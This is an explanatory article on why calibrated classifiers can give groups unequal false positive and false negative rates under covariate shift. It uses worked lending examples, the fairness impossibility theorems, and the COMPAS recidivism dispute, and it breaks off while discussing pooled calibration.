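# Unequal error rates from covariate shift in calibrated classifiers, and what audits can tell about their cause

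## What are calibration, error rates and covariate shift?

A classifier is a rule for sorting cases into categories, usually learned by a computer from past records. Banks use classifiers to predict which borrowers will default, and some American courts use them to predict which defendants will reoffend. Because people gain or lose by these predictions, researchers and regulators check whether a classifier makes more mistakes about one group than another, and they often find that it does. One possible reason is that the model's estimates for a group are wrong. A less obvious one is that the groups differ in income, health or other inputs to the model, in which case even a model that gives every person the correct probability can raise false alarms at different rates for each group.

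### A lender with a thousand loans

Suppose a lender has made 1,000 loans and wants to phone likely defaulters before they miss a payment. The lender knows each borrower's income, debts and record of late payments. Statisticians call such facts covariates and write them X. The outcome, Y, is 1 for a borrower who defaults and 0 for one who repays. Two hundred of the borrowers will default, so the base rate, the share of borrowers with Y = 1, is 20 per cent. Each borrower also belongs to a group, written A, such as younger or older, which the lender may or may not use to predict default.

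A borrower's true risk is P(Y=1 | X), the share of defaulters among all borrowers with the same covariates. It is "true" only relative to those covariates. Two borrowers with identical files have the same true risk even if one is about to lose their job, because the files don't include employment data. If that data were added, their true risks would differ.

Nobody observes the true risk directly. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in the *Classification* chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning* that the number of possible combinations of covariates grows exponentially with the number of covariates, so past records are rarely enough to count defaults for each combination. A classifier therefore estimates the risk with a score, R. If the score differs systematically from the true risk for some group, the estimation is biased.

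The lender turns the score into a decision by flagging everyone at or above a threshold. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed default and a needless phone call were equally bad, it would be one half. Barocas and colleagues imagine a bank that is deciding whom to lend to and loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. That bank should refuse anyone whose risk of default exceeds one in seven, the point at which expected gain and expected loss cancel.

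Suppose the phoning lender's classifier gives only three scores. Of the borrowers, 740 score 0.10, 100 score 0.30 and 160 score 0.60. With a threshold of 0.50, the lender flags the 160 borrowers who score 0.60. Once the loans have ended, it can make a confusion matrix, a table that compares its decisions with the outcomes.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 64 | 160 |
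| Not flagged | 104 | 736 | 840 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share flagged among people without the outcome, P(flagged | Y=0). The lender flagged 64 of the 800 who repaid, or 8 per cent. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share not flagged among people with the outcome, P(not flagged | Y=1). The lender did not flag 104 of the 200 who defaulted, or 52 per cent. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share with the outcome among people flagged, P(Y=1 | flagged). Of the 160 people the lender flagged, 96 defaulted, or 60 per cent.

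Each of these rates is a share of a different group of people. The 64 borrowers whom the lender phoned needlessly make up 8 per cent of those who repaid but 40 per cent of those it flagged, so someone can choose the figure that makes the classifier look better or worse. In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, critics pointed to unequal false positive rates and other researchers to equal predictive values, as Carey and Wu (2022) recount in *The Fairness Field Guide*. Which rate matters most depends partly on how the classifier is used. When a screening test leads only to a second look, missed cases may be the main worry, but when the decision is whether to detain someone, a false positive means locking up a person who would not have offended (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

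For the lender above, "positive" means default, the event to predict, even though it is unwelcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, take repayment as the positive outcome. Their false positive is therefore a borrower who looked safe and defaulted, whom the lender would count as a false negative. Barocas and colleagues call this reversal a frequent source of confusion, and it is worth checking which outcome is positive in each of two credit studies before comparing their figures.

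### Calibration for everyone and for each group

A score is calibrated when it matches how often the outcome occurs. For example, if a model predicts a 70 per cent chance of diabetes for a certain kind of patient, about 70 out of 100 such patients should have the disease (Pampari and Ermon, 2020, *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*). The lender's score is calibrated if 74 of the 740 borrowers at 0.10 default, 30 of the 100 at 0.30, and 96 of the 160 at 0.60. In symbols, P(Y=1 | R=r) = r for every score r. This is pooled calibration, because it groups together everyone with a given score.

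Group calibration asks for the same match within each group separately: P(Y=1 | R=r, A=a) = r for every score r and every group a. The difference shows up as soon as the lender splits a row of its records. Suppose that 100 of the 160 borrowers at 0.60 are older and 60 are younger. Group calibration requires 60 defaults among the older borrowers and 36 among the younger. If the counts are 66 and 30 instead, the total is still 96 and pooled calibration still holds exactly, yet the score is too low for older borrowers, who default at a rate of 66 per cent, and too high for younger ones, who default at 50. (A stricter requirement, multicalibration, covers many overlapping groups at once.)

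Group calibration also appears in textbooks as sufficiency, though the two differ slightly. Sufficiency requires only that borrowers with the same score default at the same rate in every group, even if that rate differs from the score. If borrowers at 0.60 defaulted 70 per cent of the time in both groups, the score would satisfy sufficiency without being calibrated, and the lender could fix it by replacing 0.60 with 0.70. Barocas and colleagues prove that such a relabelling always exists, so they treat the two properties as essentially equivalent. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, also match sufficiency with calibration in each group.

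A calibrated score can still be useless for making decisions. If the lender gave all 1,000 borrowers a score of 0.20, the score would have perfect pooled calibration, since 200 of them default, but it would not help the lender decide whom to phone. A score equal to the true risk is always calibrated over the whole population, but a calibrated score need not equal the true risk. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. A calibrated score of 0.60 describes the group of borrowers who received it and does not establish any one borrower's risk.

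Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, requires every group to have the same false positive rate (FPR) and the same false negative rate. Formally, the decision must be independent of group among people with the same outcome. Suppose the lender flags 8 per cent of the older borrowers who repay and 14 per cent of the younger borrowers who repay. The lender then violates equalized odds, with an error-rate gap of 6 percentage points in FPR.

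Textbooks call this condition separation. Pfohl and colleagues use "separation" for the score and "equalized odds" for the decision made from it. The distinction matters because a score that satisfies separation gives equal error rates at every common threshold, whereas a decision might have equal error rates at one threshold by chance. If ⊥ stands for "is independent of", separation is R ⊥ A | Y and sufficiency is Y ⊥ A | R. Separation compares the scores of people who had the same outcome, while sufficiency compares the outcomes of people who had the same score. A classifier can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

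### Covariate shift

The term covariate shift comes from work on samples that do not resemble the population. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, considered what to do when covariates are distributed differently in the data than in the population of interest, as happens in sample surveys. The remedy is to weight each observation by how common its covariates are in the population divided by how common they are in the data. If borrowers under 30 make up 10 per cent of a lender's records but 30 per cent of its future customers, each of their records counts three times, and each older borrower's record counts as seven-ninths of a record.

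Shimodaira showed that in large samples these weights are the best choice when the model is too simple for the true relationship, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. The line cannot follow the whole curve, and the weights make it fit more closely where most of the population lies. When the model has the right form, the ordinary unweighted fit is best.

Later writers used the term loosely. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected definitions from seven works and found that they conflicted. In one, the relationship between covariates and outcome changes, while in others it has to stay fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues defined covariate shift as a change in P(X) between training and deployment while P(Y | X) stays the same, and limited the term to problems in which the covariates cause the outcome.

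Covariate shift can arise at deployment, for example when a lender trains a classifier on customers in a large city and then opens a branch in a university town. The new applicants are younger and have thinner credit files, but a given file carries the same risk as before. The classifier's estimates may be worse for these applicants because it learned from few files like theirs. A model that had learned the true relationship between files and risk would remain calibrated in both places, as Pampari and Ermon observe, but real models usually only approximate it.

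Covariate shift can occur between groups within a single population. Pfohl and colleagues define it as a difference between groups in the distribution of X, while P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | X). For example, younger borrowers might have lower incomes and shorter credit records than older borrowers, but younger and older borrowers with the same file default at the same rate. The lender may have trained its classifier on the same population it scores, in which case there is no mismatch between the two for reweighting to correct. Because group membership adds no information about default once the lender knows X, the true risk given X is correct, and therefore calibrated, for both groups. Adding group membership to a model that already captures this risk would not improve it.

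Outcome shift breaks that last condition, because the same X has a different true risk in different groups or at different times. This would happen if employers laid off younger staff first and the files did not record job security. Outcome shift over time is usually called concept shift or concept drift. Under label shift, the base rate changes but the covariates of people with a given outcome keep the same distribution. This assumption suits cases where the outcome causes the covariates. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a disease whose prevalence changes while its symptoms stay the same. A cough then becomes a stronger or weaker sign of the disease, so label shift ordinarily changes the true risk as well.

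Label shift also occurs between groups. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) examines predictions of in-hospital death for intensive-care patients. It attributes a difference in accuracy between African American and Caucasian patients entirely to the groups' different death rates.

An auditor who finds unequal error rates usually has to work back to their cause, which may be that the model is wrong about a group or that the groups differ in their covariates. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, write that clinical risk models routinely perform well overall while their error rates differ materially between groups of patients. The lender with error rates of 8 and 14 per cent is in the same position. Its scores may be too high for younger borrowers, or they may be correct for everybody, and more of the younger borrowers who went on to repay may have had a real risk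 above the threshold, given their files. Pfohl and colleagues argue that we should expect differences in performance even with an optimal model and representative data, because groups in an unequal society differ in their covariates and outcomes. More data and a better fit would not remove such differences, though they might well remove an error in the scores.

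## Why do correct probabilities give groups different error rates, and by how much?

The lender's false positives are repayers whose covariates make them look risky. If a larger share of one group's repayers look risky, that group has a higher false positive rate even when every probability is correct. Similarly, a group has a higher false negative rate if a larger share of its defaulters look safe.

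### Error rates as averages over a group

Let r(x) be the true risk of a borrower with covariates x, and let f(x | a) describe how common those covariates are in group a. Suppose the lender uses the true risk itself as its score and flags everyone with r(x) at or above a threshold t. Among borrowers with covariates x, a share r(x) will default and a share 1 − r(x) will repay. To get the group's false positive rate, we add up the repayers whom the lender flags and divide by all the group's repayers. With continuous covariates the sums become integrals:

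FPR(a) = [∫ over r(x) ≥ t of (1 − r(x)) f(x | a) dx] ÷ [∫ (1 − r(x)) f(x | a) dx]

FNR(a) = [∫ over r(x) < t of r(x) f(x | a) dx] ÷ [∫ r(x) f(x | a) dx]

The denominator in the first line is the share of the group that repays, and in the second line it is the base rate. Under covariate shift between groups, r(x) is the same function for every group, and the lender applies the same threshold to everyone. Only f(x | a) depends on the group, so any error-rate gap must come from differences in f(x | a). Short and Mohler (2020) wrote down integrals of this kind in *A Fully Bayesian, Logistic Regression Tracking Algorithm for Mitigating Disparate Misclassification* and noted that gaps can appear even when the model's parameters are exactly right.

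Covariates affect error rates only through the risk r(x) they imply. If two groups had different jobs but the same distribution of true risks, their error rates would be identical. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call the distribution of r(x) within a group its risk distribution. This distribution and the threshold determine every rate in the confusion matrix.

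In a small example, the lender has 1,000 borrowers in each of two groups, A and B. Each borrower has a true risk of 0.10, 0.30 or 0.70, and the lender phones anyone whose risk is 0.40 or above.

| True risk | A: borrowers | A: default | A: repay | B: borrowers | B: default | B: repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 600 | 60 | 540 | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 90 | 210 | 300 | 90 | 210 |
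| 0.70 (flagged) | 100 | 70 | 30 | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 | 780 | 1,000 | 460 | 540 |

The score is calibrated within each group, and a phone call is equally justified in both because 70 per cent of the people flagged in each group default. Yet the false positive rate is 3.8 per cent in A (30 out of 780) and 27.8 per cent in B (150 out of 540). The false negative rate is 68.2 per cent in A (150 out of 220) and 23.9 per cent in B (110 out of 460).

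B's false positive rate is 7.2 times A's, for two reasons. B has five times as many borrowers at 0.70, and so five times as many who get a call and then repay. B also has fewer repayers in total, 540 against A's 780, and dividing by this smaller number raises the ratio by a further factor of 1.44. A borrower at 0.70 has the same 30 per cent chance of a needless call in either group.

### The gap does not need unequal base rates

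Groups with the same base rate can have different error rates, because the base rate is only the average of the risk distribution, and distributions with the same average can have very different shapes. The default rates of 22 per cent in A and 46 per cent in B therefore don't by themselves determine the groups' error rates. Suppose group C has 400 borrowers at 0.10, none at 0.30 and 600 at 0.70. It has 40 + 420 = 460 defaults, the same number as B. Its false positive rate is 180 out of 540, or 33.3 per cent, compared with 27.8 per cent for B. Its false negative rate is 40 out of 460, or 8.7 per cent, compared with 23.9 per cent for B.

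B and C differ in how well the covariates sort people. B has 300 borrowers whose files are fairly uninformative, and C has none. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the base rate fixes the average of a risk distribution whatever covariates the model uses, while the shape around that average depends entirely on the choice of covariates. Estimated risks stay near the average when the covariates are uninformative and move towards 0 or 1 as the covariates become more informative.

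An auditor who finds equal base rates therefore can't conclude that a remaining gap in error rates is the model's fault. A higher false positive rate also doesn't mean that the model has poorer information about a group. Suppose the lender lost the covariate that separates B's 200 borrowers at 0.10 from 100 of those at 0.70. It would have to give all 300 their average risk of 0.30, and would stop phoning the 100. The score would still be calibrated, but B's false positive rate would fall from 27.8 to 22.2 per cent, and its false negative rate would rise from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent.

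Corbett-Davies and Goel used real data from Broward County, Florida, to predict rearrest for violent offences. They measured their model by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, although Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. When they deliberately made the scores of Black defendants less accurate, the false positive rates became equal only once that group's AUC had dropped to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

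### Infra-marginality

Now suppose the lender advertises to safe customers and gains 500 new borrowers in group B, all with a true risk of 0.10. It phones none of them and treats its existing customers as before. Of the 500, 450 repay and 50 default. B's false positive rate drops from 27.8 per cent (150 out of 540) to 15.2 per cent (150 out of 990). Its false negative rate rises from 23.9 to 31.4 per cent, because the lender misses the 50 new defaulters.

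| Group | Base rate | PPV | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 70% | 3.8% | 68.2% |
| B | 46% | 70% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| C | 46% | 70% | 33.3% | 8.7% |
| B with 500 more at 0.10 | 34% | 70% | 15.2% | 31.4% |

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold, where the lender's decision could go either way and a stricter standard for one group would be visible. Error rates also count people far from the margin, whose treatment nobody disputes, so adding or removing such people changes the rates. The term comes from research on police searches, where the problem has long complicated tests for discrimination.

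Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a case in which a policy that arguably harms a group improves its false positive rate. Suppose prosecutors begin to enforce minor drug laws mainly against Black residents. The newly arrested people have a low risk of violence, so judges release them before trial. The number of wrongly detained Black defendants stays the same while the total number who would not have offended grows, so the false positive rate for Black defendants falls.

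The same authors note that a higher false positive rate can mean that a group has a higher base rate or that it faces a lower threshold, and the rate alone can't distinguish the two. (Some writers use the word differently. Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, define a classifier's infra-marginality as the share of people whose decision differs from the one that a single threshold on true risk would give. By that definition the lender's infra-marginality is zero in all four rows of the table.)

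### What equal predictive values imply

The examples show that a gap can arise, and several results show when one must arise and how large it has to be.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier, good or bad. With p for the base rate, it is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

We can derive it by counting. In a group of n people, the classifier correctly flags (1 − FNR) × p × n. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives. Dividing that number by the (1 − p) × n people without the outcome gives the false positive rate. For group A, the three factors are 0.282, 0.429 and 0.318, and their product is 0.038.

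If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, the middle factor is the same for both but the first differs, so their false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal unless the classifier flags nobody correctly or makes no false alarms. Keeping PPV at 70 per cent in both groups while lowering B's false positive rate to A's 3.8 per cent would raise B's false negative rate from 23.9 to 89.5 per cent. That would mean phoning about 69 of the 500 borrowers at 0.70 and not phoning the rest.

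Groups B and C have different error rates even though they have the same base rate and the same PPV. The identity allows equal error rates in this case but doesn't require them. In both groups, the false positive rate is 0.365 times the share of defaulters the lender catches. The lender catches a larger share in C, so C also has a higher false positive rate.

Chouldechova also shows that the gap in false positive rates can't exceed the total variation distance between the two groups' scores among people without the outcome. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of scores. For the repayers in A and B, it is 35.9 percentage points, while the actual gap at a threshold of 0.40 is 23.9 points. If the lender lowered the threshold to 0.20, so that it also phoned everyone with a score of 0.30, the false positive rates would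 be 30.8 and 66.7 per cent, and the gap would equal the limit.

Lowering the threshold also makes the groups' positive predictive values (PPVs) unequal. Forty per cent of the people flagged in A would now default, against 55 per cent in B, though every score is still correct. PPV is the average risk of everyone above the threshold, so it depends on the risk distribution too. The groups had equal PPVs before only because everyone above 0.40 had the same risk. Calibration therefore doesn't guarantee the equal PPVs that Chouldechova's argument starts from.

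### What calibration implies

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, worked with scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They assumed covariate shift between groups, although they did not use the term, and asked for three properties:

- calibration within each group;
- the same average score in both groups among people without the outcome;
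- the same average score in both groups among people with the outcome.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" considers three properties: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people who don't. It proves that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the covariates predict every outcome with certainty. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. If the three properties hold only approximately, then either the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect.

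The proof works by adding up scores, and *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows it as a picture. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the outcome. In group A they add up to 220, and 220 people default. A perfect classifier would give all 220 points to the defaulters. The lender's classifier gives them 82 and gives the other 138 to people who repay, so the repayers' surplus equals the defaulters' shortfall.

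Spread over 780 repayers, 138 points make an average score of 0.177. Pleiss and colleagues call this average the generalized false positive rate. Spread over 220 defaulters, the same points make an average shortfall of 0.627, the generalized false negative rate. The second figure is larger than the first by a factor of 780/220, about 3.5, and no calibrated score for group A can change that factor. In symbols, if μ is the base rate,

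generalized FNR = (1 − μ)/μ × generalized FPR.

On a graph with one rate on each axis, this relation is a straight line through the origin. For B the factor is 540/460, about 1.2, so B's line is flatter. The two lines meet only at the origin, where both rates are zero and prediction is perfect. The far end of each line represents the score that gives everyone in the group the group's base rate.

Pleiss and colleagues then found that designers can sometimes equalize just one of the rates and keep calibration, but the method is unattractive because it makes predictions worse for the group with the better rate. The designer replaces the scores of randomly selected members of that group with the group average until the rates match.

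Without better covariates, no calibrated score could give A and B equal generalized false positive rates or equal generalized false negative rates. B's false positive rate is 0.344. If the lender discarded everything it knew about group A and scored all its members 0.22, A's rate would rise only from 0.177 to 0.22. A's false negative rate is 0.627, and scoring everyone in B at 0.46 would raise B's only from 0.404 to 0.54.

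These generalized rates are average scores, and they can move differently from the error rates of a decision. Group C is better sorted than group B and lies closer to the origin on the same line, with a generalized false positive rate of 0.30 compared with 0.344 for B. But at a threshold of 0.40, C has the higher ordinary false positive rate.

Two groups with unequal base rates and correct scores can still satisfy equalized odds at a particular threshold. For example, group D might have 500 borrowers at 0.10 and 300 at 0.50, and group E 400 at 0.25 and 400 at 0.75, so the base rates are 25 and 50 per cent. With a threshold of 0.40, the lender flags 25 per cent of repayers in each group (150 of D's 600 and 100 of E's 400) and misses 25 per cent of defaulters (50 of D's 200 and 100 of E's 400). Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem still holds, because the average scores of repayers and of defaulters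 differ between the groups. Chouldechova's identity also holds, because the PPVs are 50 and 75 per cent.

### When the gap must favour one group

D and E have an odd pattern of risks. In order of increasing risk, the members come from D, then E, then D, then E. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, showed that equal error rates are impossible without such alternation.

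The condition is the monotone likelihood ratio property, which holds if the ratio of a score's frequency in one group to its frequency in the other never falls as the score rises. The ratios of B to A are 200/600, 300/300 and 500/100, or 0.33, 1 and 5, so the property holds here. Many familiar pairs of distributions have it, such as two bell curves with the same width. Camp cites Gaebler and Goel, who found the pattern in predictive models for recidivism, loan approvals, police searches and law school admissions.

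Camp also assumes that the scores satisfy sufficiency and that higher scores go with higher rates of the outcome. The scores need not be probabilities, so the result covers tools that rate people from 1 to 10.

Under these conditions, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate at every threshold that flags some people but not others. The classifier also flags a larger share of that group, with a PPV at least as high as the other group's. If the base rates were equal, the two score distributions would have to be identical. Groups B and C have equal base rates but different distributions, so they cannot meet the condition, as the ratios of C to B (2, 0 and 1.2) show.

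Camp's theorem also puts a floor under the gap. Call the group with the higher base rate P and the other Q. At least one of these must hold:

- FNR of Q ÷ FNR of P is at least the base rate of P ÷ the base rate of Q;
- FPR of P ÷ FPR of Q is at least the share of Q without the outcome ÷ the share of P without it.

Both inequalities hold for our lender, where P is B and Q is A. The ratio of false negative rates is 68.2/23.9, or 2.85, and the floor is 46/22, or 2.09. The ratio of false positive rates is 7.2, and the floor is 78/54, or 1.44.

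At least one of the two error-rate ratios must always be at or above the floor. Each is the floor multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' errors per head. A has 150 missed defaulters per thousand borrowers and B has 110, so the false negative ratio is 2.09 × 150/110. This would drop below the floor only if B had more missed defaulters per head than A, which would require some score below the threshold to be more common in B. Because the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises, every score above the threshold would then be at least as common in B as in A. B would therefore have at least as many false alarms per head, so the false positive ratio would be at or above the floor.

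With base rates of 1 and 2 per cent, the floor for false negatives is 2, but the floor for false positives is only 99/98, or about 1.01. A classifier has to meet only one of these floors, so the theorem guarantees very little about some classifiers of rare events. The actual gap can be much larger than the floor. Camp warns against using the bounds to set an expected range for the gap, and against testing for the likelihood-ratio property before comparing error rates.

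Where the property does hold, the size of the gap changes with the threshold in a regular way. B's false positive rate is 2.2 times A's at a threshold of 0.20 and 7.2 times A's at 0.40, because the ratio of B's numbers to A's is highest at the top of the scale. The difference between the two rates, however, falls from 35.9 to 23.9 percentage points. A lender who raised the threshold could therefore report that the gap had shrunk by a third, using the difference, or that it had more than tripled, using the ratio.

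### COMPAS

All of this work grew up around one dispute. COMPAS is a commercial tool that gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, where courts used them mainly in deciding whom to release before trial, and matched them to later criminal records. It counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and a new arrest within two years as the outcome. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* prints the counts from which these rates come:

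| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS tool was biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that the tool's predictive values were about equal for the two groups. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company, now called Equivant, objects that ProPublica chose statistics that ignore the groups' different base rates.

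Chouldechova's identity shows that both sides' numbers could be right. With base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, a tool with equal PPVs had to have unequal error rates. The PPV was slightly higher for Black defendants, which narrowed the gap in false positive rates. If it had been 59.1 per cent, as it was for white defendants, and the false negative rate had stayed the same, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 53 per cent.

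Camp reanalysed the same data and found the scores approximately calibrated for both groups. The likelihood ratio also rose with the score, as the theorem requires. In ProPublica's counts, the false negative rate for white defendants was 1.71 times that for Black defendants, above the floor of 1.31. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times that for white defendants, above the floor of 1.25. Camp had expected both inequalities to hold at this threshold, because a score of 5 was about equally common in the two groups. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high, so the ratio grew with the threshold here too.

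This is good evidence that the gap ProPublica found could have arisen even if the scores meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. It is weaker evidence that the scores were right, because Camp's theorem takes the distribution of scores as given, and a calibrated score can still be a poor one. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants' risk only by postcode. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated. But because the bank ignores income and credit history, it gives high risk scores to many creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas, and refuses them loans.

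Chouldechova examined whether other recorded facts explained the difference. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as great for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.72, so these covariates explained only part of the gap. The rest is hard to interpret because COMPAS also uses questionnaire answers, which the regression did not include. Those answers might explain the remaining gap, or COMPAS might have been using them badly.

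Corbett-Davies and Goel built their own model of violent reoffending from all the data ProPublica had released. Twenty-one per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence, and the two groups' estimated risk distributions differed considerably. They argue that the distributions would differ to some extent whatever covariates were used, because the average of each has to match the group's base rate. This argument applies to the risk of rearrest, which, as they acknowledge, only approximates the risk of reoffending. Police may not catch offenders equally often in both groups.

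*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had put together its two-year dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake substantially affected the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. This is expected when a dataset contains too many reoffenders, because each error rate is calculated only among people with the same outcome, while PPV is calculated across both outcomes. ProPublica's central error rates therefore change little, but the PPVs in the table and the floors calculated from its base rates are less reliable.

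### Can the rates be nearly equal?

The impossibility results concern exact equality, but few people would object to a gap of one percentage point. Chouldechova already noted that if a designer lets the PPVs differ a little, for instance by using a different threshold for each group, the range of attainable error rates widens quickly.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) base their reply on this point in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They first consider accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. If a classifier's false positive rate (FPR) equals its false negative rate (FNR), its accuracy is the same at every base rate, so equal accuracy across groups conflicts only mildly with equal error rates. If the groups' base rates differ by 20 percentage points and we tolerate differences of 5 points in FPR, FNR and accuracy, about three quarters of all combinations of FPR and FNR remain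 possible.

They then replaced accuracy with PPV and had a computer count the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity for both groups. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many solutions when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes up to 20. They found the most solutions when both base rates were near 50 per cent.

Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets, including school examinations in Ukraine and loans in Taiwan. For each task, they looked for a list of k people that met all three tolerances and had a PPV of up to 70 per cent. Such a list existed for at least one value of k in 29 of the 32 combinations of task and grouping they tried. One of the three exceptions was the German examination in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27 per cent for rural pupils and 9 per cent for urban ones.

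This shows that the impossibility theorem is less restrictive than its name suggests. But the computer could pick anyone and chose its lists using known outcomes, while a lender has only the covariates. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would produce such a list.

They also found that parity was easier to reach with short lists. The identity suggests that this is because short lists keep both groups' false positive rates low, so the gap between them is small even if one rate is several times the other. Suppose our lender phones so few people that it misses 90 per cent of defaulters in both A and B, with a PPV of 70 per cent. The false positive rates are then 1.2 per cent in A and 3.7 per cent in B. The gap is within a tolerance of 5 points, but B's rate is three times A's. To get these rates, the lender would also have to phone about 31 of A's 100 borrowers with a default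 probability of 0.70 but only 66 of B's 500, so people with the same risk would have a 31 per cent chance of a call in A and a 13 per cent chance in B.

The case for approximate parity is much stronger when base rates are close. If both groups have a PPV of 70 per cent and a false negative rate of 50 per cent, base rates of 22 and 25 per cent give false positive rates of 6.0 and 7.1 per cent, a difference that most auditors would ignore. Base rates of 22 and 46 per cent give false positive rates of 6.0 and 18.3 per cent.

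## When does calibration on pooled data hide errors about one group?

Scores can be perfectly calibrated on pooled data and still be badly wrong for both groups, because errors in opposite directions cancel when the auditor pools the data. An auditor who finds unequal error rates therefore can't rule out wrong scores by checking pooled calibration.

### How errors cancel

Let q_A(s) and q_B(s) be the outcome rates among members of groups A and B with score s, and let w_A(s) and w_B(s) be the two groups' shares of all the people with that score. The pooled outcome rate is a weighted average:

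P(Y=1 | R=s) = w_A(s) × q_A(s) + w_B(s) × q_B(s).

Pooled calibration requires this average to equal s. The shares add up to 1, so the requirement is the same as

w_A(s) × (q_A(s) − s) + w_B(s) × (q_B(s) − s) = 0.

Unless both groups' errors are zero, they have opposite signs, and the group with the smaller share has the larger error. Among the lender's 160 borrowers with a score of 0.60, older borrowers made up 62.5 per cent and defaulted at a rate 6 percentage points above their score. Younger borrowers made up 37.5 per cent and defaulted at a rate 10 points below it. Multiplying each group's share by the size of its error gives 3.75 points for both, so the errors cancel in the pooled data.

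Pooled checks are worst at detecting errors about small groups. If B makes up 5 per cent of the people with some score, an error of 1 point in A cancels an opposite error of 19 points in B. Even if the scores are exactly right for A, an error of 10 points in B moves the pooled rate by only half a point, which an auditor could easily attribute to chance.

A score that is calibrated on pooled data is also calibrated within each group if it equals the true risk and the same covariates correspond to the same true risk in every group. In that case, there are no errors to cancel out when the groups are pooled. If either condition fails, calibration within each group is no longer guaranteed.

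### A score that merges two kinds of borrower

In the lender's original groups, A has 600 borrowers with a true risk of 0.10, 300 at 0.30 and 100 at 0.70, while B has 200, 300 and 500 at the same risks. A simpler model that doesn't distinguish borrowers at 0.10 from those at 0.30 would give them all the same score. Of these 1,400 borrowers across both groups, 260 default, so a score of 0.186 is calibrated on the pooled data.

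Among borrowers with this score, 150 of 900 in A default (16.7 per cent), as do 110 of 500 in B (22.0 per cent). The score is miscalibrated in both groups, too high for A and too low for B, because a larger share of B's borrowers with this score are of the riskier kind.

People with the same full file still have the same true risk in both groups. But the simpler model uses only part of the file. Among people who match on that part, members of B have a higher risk, so leaving out a covariate has turned covariate shift into outcome shift.

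The lender's decisions don't change, because it phones borrowers who score 0.40 or above, and everyone affected by the merger was below 0.40 before and still is. The false positive rates are therefore the same as with correct scores, 3.8 per cent in A and 27.8 per cent in B. An auditor who found the calibration error and blamed it for the gap would be wrong, since correcting the scores would not change the gap.

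### A score that misjudges one group

Now suppose B has the same risk distribution as A, so each group has 600 borrowers at 0.10, 300 at 0.30 and 100 at 0.70. The lender's model has learned to treat a feature that is common in B but unrelated to risk, such as a postcode, as a sign of high risk. It gives the high score to the 100 borrowers at 0.70 in each group and to B's 300 borrowers at 0.30, and the low score to everyone else.

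Of the 500 borrowers with the high score, 230 default, and of the 1,500 with the low score, 210 default. Scores of 0.46 and 0.14 are therefore calibrated on the pooled data, but both are too low for group A and too high for group B. Among borrowers who score 0.46, 70 per cent default in A and 40 per cent in B. Among those who score 0.14, 16.7 per cent default in A and 10 per cent in B.

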